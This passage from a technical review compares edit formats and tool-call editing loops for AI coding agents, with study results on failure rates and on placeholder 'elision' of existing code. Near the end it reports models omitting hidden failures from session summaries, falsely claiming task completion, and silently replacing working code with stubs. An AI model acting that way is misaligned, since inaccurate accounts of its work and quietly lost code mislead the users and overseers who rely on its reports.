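Liu suggests a format in which the model either writes new text or gives an instruction to copy a range of lines, so it never has to quote existing code. For the rounding change, it would copy lines 1–130 of `cart.py`, write the new return statement, and copy lines 132–300. A copy instruction stands in for unchanged code, as a placeholder comment does, but it identifies the exact lines. The model can also process the copied lines in a single pass instead of generating them one token at a time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this was about 90 times as fast for 512 tokens.

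However, small errors in the line numbers can break an edit. If the model wrote 1–129 by mistake, the tax calculation would disappear, with no comment to mark the deletion. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in correct answers by at most one, only 15% still gave the right result. A small model trained on a few hundred examples got only 12 to 17% of the Python fixes exactly right. The idea is promising in theory, but nobody has shown that a model can choose the ranges reliably.

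### What quoting the old code may be good for

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Completion to Editing* that the quoted code can be useful because it makes the model find and check the right place before changing anything, somewhat like thinking aloud. They tested search/replace blocks for autocompletion, in which a model fills a gap in existing code. The usual method, fill-in-the-middle, gives the model the code before and after the gap and has it write only the missing part. In their method, the model first copies the gap's marker and about ten surrounding lines, then writes the replacement.

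A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 20,000 such examples, mixed with general coding questions, beat the original model's fill-in-the-middle scores on four of five benchmarks and was 0.1 points behind on the fifth. It took about the same time. Copies trained on the same gaps with ordinary chat prompts did worse.

Search/replace blocks also let the model repair the code around the gap. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues planted errors in that code, their model restored the exact correct version in 33% of cases. Fill-in-the-middle scored zero because it can't change the surrounding code.

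This supports quoting, but the study did not include unified diffs, so it doesn't show that search/replace blocks are better than them. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that longer quotations help. Their text-anchored diffs scored almost 9 points higher when the anchors had at least three lines of context. Some of the extra tokens used for context therefore improve accuracy.

The benefit depends on how exactly a model can copy the old code. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 44% on one completion benchmark with ordinary prompts and 7% with search/replace blocks. The Gemini models often misquoted the old code or left out the marker for the gap. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with search/replace blocks in *Diff-XYZ*, so the problem may have been particular models or the unfamiliar marker.

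### Why unified diffs won in 2023 and lost later

Aider's result and the later ones look contradictory, but the studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Model | How it learned the format | Kind of unified diff | Task | Unified diff | Search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Prompt | No line numbers, whole blocks, flexible patching | Moving long methods | 61% | 20% |
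| Glukhov and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Prompt with an example | Line numbers, strict patching | Writing down a known change | 81% | 95% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Fine-tuning | Text anchors, old and new lines interleaved | Short edits | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt | Git style | Programming exercises | 52.4% | 55.6% |

The last comparison is the weakest. A difference of 3.2 points is seven exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance.

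The style of the hunks explains a good part of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues wrote the same text-anchored diffs in three styles. The average pass rate was 45.1% when context, removed lines and added lines were mixed together, as in an ordinary unified diff. It was 54.4% when the model rewrote the passage as a block, close to the 55.9% for search/replace blocks. For complete functions, block rewriting scored 57.3% and search/replace 56.7%. Switching between old and new lines apparently lowers the pass rate, and a model that replaces a whole block does little of it.

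Aider prompted models for whole blocks, so its unified diffs were more like the successful block rewrites than the interleaved diffs that later did badly. Its patching program also applied diffs despite many errors that the program in *Diff-XYZ* would have rejected. GPT-4o's unified diffs usually listed the right lines but still failed to apply, the kind of error that flexible patching can repair.

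These differences explain why Aider's unified diffs did well, but not why its search/replace blocks did so badly. The model is a more likely reason for that, since GPT-4o did far better with search/replace blocks on the same benchmark a few months later. AI companies now train their models on particular edit formats, so a ranking from 2023 is a poor guide to how the formats rank today.

Both results are probably correct for what they tested. A tool built today around a model with no special training in either format would probably do best with search/replace blocks, or with diffs that replace whole functions. Standard unified diffs with line numbers offer little advantage unless the model's developer trained it to write them.

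### No study counted elision

None of these later studies reports how often a model replaced existing code with a placeholder comment. Cheng and colleagues cite "lazy coding" with informal placeholders as a reason to study edit formats, but they measure only pass rates, failed patches, code-checker errors and tokens. In Liu's comparison of formats, a program wrote the edits, so elision could not occur. Microsoft's trial recorded whether users accepted or dismissed suggestions.

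Wang and colleagues come a little closer to measuring elision by reporting separate rates for unnecessary changes and missing required changes, which were 40.1% and 10.5% for search/replace blocks. The second rate counts requested changes that the model did not make, so it does not measure elision. Existing code that a placeholder wiped out would count as an unnecessary change, but so would a harmless edit such as a reworded comment.

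The Apply task in *Diff-XYZ* puts an upper limit on how often models severely elide code when writing whole files. The model has to write out the complete new file, often hundreds of lines long, and the benchmark scores how many distinct lines it shares with the correct file, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.99. Allowing for rounding, it can't have lost half or more of the lines in over 3% of the files. GPT-4o averaged 0.97 with a plain prompt, so its limit is 7%. A missing 20-line method in a long file would barely affect these averages, though. Glukhov and colleagues could find such gaps by comparing the saved answers with the correct files line by line.

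## Edits as tool calls: strict matching, error messages and retry

A coding agent edits files through function calls, or tool calls, rather than in a chat answer, and receives a result after each one. The usual edit tool takes a file path, the old text and the new text. It works like a search/replace block, except that the result shows at once whether the edit worked, so the model can try again if it failed. The programmer antirez, who is developing an agent that runs on local hardware, wrote in 2026 that "everybody" was using such a tool. OpenAI's patches use a different format, but they also quote old text and go through the same cycle of call, result and retry.

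### A failed call and its correction

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents the version for Claude models, which has commands to view a file, replace text, insert text and create a file. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and it must occur only once. Suppose a Claude model has to round the total in `cart.py`:

1. The model views the file. The tool returns it with a number in front of each line.
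2. The model wants to show which method it is changing, so it quotes `total()` but abbreviates the middle:

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "cart.py",
  "old_str": "    def total(self):\n        # ... existing code ...\n        return subtotal + tax",
  "new_str": "    def total(self):\n        # ... existing code ...\n        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)"
}
```

3. The tool counts how often the old text occurs in the file. The count is zero, so it leaves the file alone and returns an error: "No match found for replacement. Please check your text and try again."
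4. The model views lines 120 to 131 again and sends a second call, in which the old text is only the line `return subtotal + tax` with its indentation.
5. The tool finds one match, replaces it and reports success.

If `estimate()` ended with the same line, the tool would instead return the number of matches and a request for more context.

### What the loop catches

The first call failed because of a placeholder, although the error message doesn't mention it. As with search/replace blocks in a chat answer, the outcome depends on where the model abbreviates:

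| What the model does | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Abbreviates the old text | Rejects the edit and leaves the file unchanged |
| Copies the old text exactly but puts a placeholder in the new text | Applies the edit, and the code is lost |
| Copies the old text exactly but leaves some of it out of the new text, with no comment | Applies the edit, and the code is lost |
| Deletes a method and inserts it elsewhere with a placeholder for a body | Applies both edits, and the body is lost |
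| Replaces the whole file with an abbreviated version | Saves the file, if the tool allows overwriting |

For the edit that made small orders ship for free, the model would receive the same success message as for a correct one.

Strict matching does limit the damage, because a replacement can't remove code that the model hasn't quoted. In step 4, only one line was at risk. OpenAI advises developers to encourage small, focused changes, which put fewer lines at risk.

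The limit doesn't apply when an agent writes a whole file. Many agents have a tool for this, and an agent that can run shell commands can overwrite a file without using an edit tool. Writing a whole file is riskier still when the model has read only part of it. Anthropic's tool lets developers cap how much of a long file the model sees, and the sample code sets the cap at 10,000 characters. A model that has seen only the first part of `cart.py` can still replace one line safely, but it can't write out a complete new version of the file.

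### Reading again and running tests

Reading a file before editing it makes a model less likely to quote it from memory, and helps when the user has changed the file in the meantime. The edit tool in *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a software package from an independent developer, returns an error if the model has not read the file earlier in the conversation.

A model that rereads the file after an edit could detect a placeholder comment and restore the missing code, since the original is usually still in its input from the first reading. How often models detect their own placeholders this way is unknown. Code deleted without a placeholder would be harder to detect.

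Anthropic also recommends running tests after an edit, or at least checking the syntax. Its sample program passes the new file to Python's parser, which would accept the edit that dropped the shipping charge. A test for an order under 50 would fail, and the agent could pass that failure back to the model. But this works only if a test covers the deleted code.

### How often edits fail

Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, counted failed edits while models worked on 500 real issues from Python projects, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They used SWE-agent, an open-source agent that edits by string replacement, and compared it with a tool of their own. In their tool, the model refers to a function or class by name, such as `cart.py::Cart::total`, and a program finds it in the syntax tree. These are the failed edits per task:

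| Model | String replacement | Edits by name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 12.0 |

The counts are rough because Kim and colleagues searched the logs for the name of the edit command followed by "error" or "fail", which could also match a successful edit to code that contains those words. They blame most failures on inexact quotations, but also report that the logs contained no messages about missing or duplicated text.

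A failed edit usually raises the bill more than it reduces the chance of solving the task. When GPT-5-mini kept the new tool for reading code but returned to string replacement for edits, it solved 60.6% of the tasks instead of 62.0%, while the bill rose from $102 to $141. GPT-5-nano made more failed edits with the new tool but solved 40.4% of the tasks instead of 19.6%, because it kept retrying where it had previously stopped.

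Retrying doesn't always work, though. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which SWE-agent sent 183 unsuccessful replacement commands for one file before reaching its spending limit.

Editing by name changes where elision can occur. To delete `shipping_zone()`, the model only has to name it, not quote its 20 lines, so there is nothing to abbreviate. But to change one line of `total()` by replacing the method, it has to write all 12 lines, and the tool has no quoted old text to check. The tool rejects edits that would leave a syntax error, but this check would miss a method containing only a placeholder comment and `pass`, which is valid Python.

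Another remedy is flexible patching, which *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends. The paper attributes most agent errors to strict edit tools but gives no figure.

### Cline's and Zed's results

Cline, a coding agent, has one tool for writing whole files and another for search/replace edits. Cline's *Improving Diff Edits by 10%* reports that its developers found in 2025 that models often sent search/replace blocks in the wrong order, even though the prompt specified the order. A program that looks for each block below the previous one can't apply a change to `total()` after a change to `load()` if `load()` comes later in the file. Cline's new program accepts the blocks in any order.

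The same update gave each family of models the markers that suited it, with minus and plus signs for Anthropic's and angle brackets for Google's and xAI's. The success rate of edits rose by over 10% on average, with gains of nearly 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over 21% for GPT-4.1 and almost 15% for Claude Opus 4.

Cline doesn't give the original success rates or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started at 70%, a gain of 25% could mean a new rate of 87.5% or 95%. Both changes came out together, so their separate effects are unknown.

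The makers of the Zed editor published more detail about a smaller test. The model has to take the error handling out of a function in the Rust language and copy it verbatim into a new function. Zed runs this one task 100 times per model. Syvokon, in *agent*, a change to Zed's code, reports these pass rates:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 100% |
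| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 98% |

Syvokon had rewritten the editing prompt to address Gemini's common mistakes and added an example, but the test also became easier to pass. The new file originally had to match a single reference version, apart from blank lines, but after the change it could match any of seven. Syvokon also added an instruction not to write any comments, so a model that moved the code correctly but added comments would have failed only the earlier version. Gemini's editing probably improved, but by less than 51 points.

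Neither company measured elision. Cline reports whether edits succeeded, but an edit can succeed with a placeholder in its new text. Zed's test sets an upper limit on elision, because a file with a missing body would not match any of the reference versions and so would fail. GPT-4.1 therefore elided nothing in 100 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro elided code in at most 14. This is only mildly reassuring, because the code to move was nine lines long and models mostly elide longer passages.

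### Formats learned in training

Cline and Zed adapted their tools and prompts to existing models. OpenAI instead trained its models to use a particular tool, as it did with GPT-4.1 and the V4A patch format. But according to the sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the patch tool always printed "Done!", even after a failed patch, so the model had to look for warnings above that line.

Training did not eliminate formatting errors. OpenAI's *fix*, a code change to its command-line agent Codex, made the program more tolerant of invalid calls because GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote them. The mistake was predictable, so the program could recover from it.

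In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it had post-trained on a predefined tool called `apply_patch`. Developers can enable it without describing it in the prompt. If a patch fails, the coding tool returns the status "failed" with an explanation, and the model can reread the file and send another patch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that the predefined tool reduced patch failures by 35% in testing. It doesn't give the original failure rate, so the drop could have been from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%.

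Part of the gain may come from the new tool accepting patches as plain text, which avoids the backslashes that JSON requires. That would fit Aider's earlier finding that some models wrote worse code inside JSON. *freeform apply_patch tool* records that OpenAI had already made this change in Codex for GPT-5. OpenAI kept a JSON version for its openly available models, which couldn't send plain text to a tool.

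Anthropic similarly builds its edit tool into its models, and developers can't change the tool's arguments. This kind of training could also discourage elision. If a company rewards a model when the edited program passes its tests, a model that replaces working code with a placeholder would sometimes lose the reward. That is a guess, and OpenAI's failure rate isn't evidence either way because it covers only patches that fail.

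Two remarks in OpenAI's guides suggest that the tendency to shorten output persisted. In isolated cases, GPT-4.1 was resistant to producing very long, repetitive output, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one, and OpenAI advised developers to demand the full output or break up the task. GPT-5.1 could be too concise, at the expense of complete answers. A small patch avoids copying 299 unchanged lines, the kind of repetitive output that these models were most likely to cut short.

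### Line tags

The tools so far make the model retype old text to prove that it knows what it is replacing. antirez found this wasteful on a local machine, where generating tokens is slow, and designed a tool that uses tags instead. When the model reads a file, each line arrives with its number and a four-character checksum, a short code calculated from the line's content:

```
130:kT7w        tax = subtotal * 0.20
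131:Zp3e        return subtotal + tax
```

To round the total, the model sends the line number 131, the tag `Zp3e` and the replacement line. The tool recalculates the tag from the current file. If somebody has changed the line since the model read it, the tags will almost certainly differ and the edit fails. If the model sends line number 130 by mistake, the edit fails for the same reason.

The savings are largest for deletions. Quoting the old text of `shipping_zone()` to delete it takes about 200 tokens. Listing its 20 line numbers with their tags, which average 2.5 tokens each, takes perhaps 100. But the tags also add about 750 tokens to `cart.py` when the model reads it. Reading is much faster than writing, so tags often save time overall, but an agent that reads many files and changes few lines might be slower with them. antirez did not measure the savings, and reports only that edits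 with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash seemed much faster and more reliable.

With tags, a model doesn't have to copy old code, so it has no chance to abbreviate that code, but it can still write placeholders in the new text.

### How common elision is in the models of late 2026

There appears to be no published rate of placeholder elision for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of late 2026. Such a rate would most likely appear in a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists several coding benchmarks and a section on misleading users, but no test named for omitted code. According to its summary, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. That is relevant to elision, but a model can elide code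 without making any claim about it.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, released earlier in 2026, for behaviour close to laziness. A blog post, *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), summarises four tests from the model's system card. In one, the model had to summarise a coding session that contained hidden failures, and it left them out 3.7% of the time. In another, it had to trace a value through misleading code. It never guessed from the names instead, while its predecessor did in 25% of cases. The other two tests covered flawed data and unfamiliar commands. None of the four required the model to reproduce a long file. The post also quotes Anthropic's warning that the tests were short "toy" evaluations and a poor guide to long sessions, where such faults are most likely.

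The most recent figures on placeholders come from Zhang and colleagues, who had open models continue real GitHub files from a function's description. When an earlier function in the file was a stub, the models wrongly put off writing 7.1% of the functions that the human programmer had written in full, compared with 0.5% when there was no earlier stub. This suggests that one placeholder left in a file can lead to more. But such stubs disappeared in chat answers, so the effect may not carry over to agents.

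Counting elision in agents' edits would not be difficult. Every replacement call contains both the old text and the new, and logs like those of Kim and colleagues contain thousands of calls. A program could find the calls that replace several old lines with a new comment, and a person could check a sample.

Until somebody does this, users' complaints are the main evidence, and they need careful reading. In *Suggestion for model improvement*, a user reports that Gemini 3 Pro, unlike Gemini 2.5, keeps inserting placeholders into production code, such as "in a real implementation we would" followed by greatly simplified code. Someone replied promising to file a feature request. In *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes) refuses to produce complete code*, another user complains of finding comments where the logic should be, and compares the result to a Stack Overflow answer that stops just before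 it becomes useful. The user says explicitly banning placeholders and TODOs made no difference.

Both users mostly describe stubs, where the model was supposed to write new logic and didn't. The model may also have replaced working code with simplified code, which would be more serious, but neither user posted the original file and the model's answer for comparison. Both say that Claude models don't have the problem. Two complaints aren't enough to establish a difference between companies, particularly since people whose files came back complete have no reason to start a thread. Google's February 2026 fix to Gemini CLI is stronger evidence that models still elide existing code.
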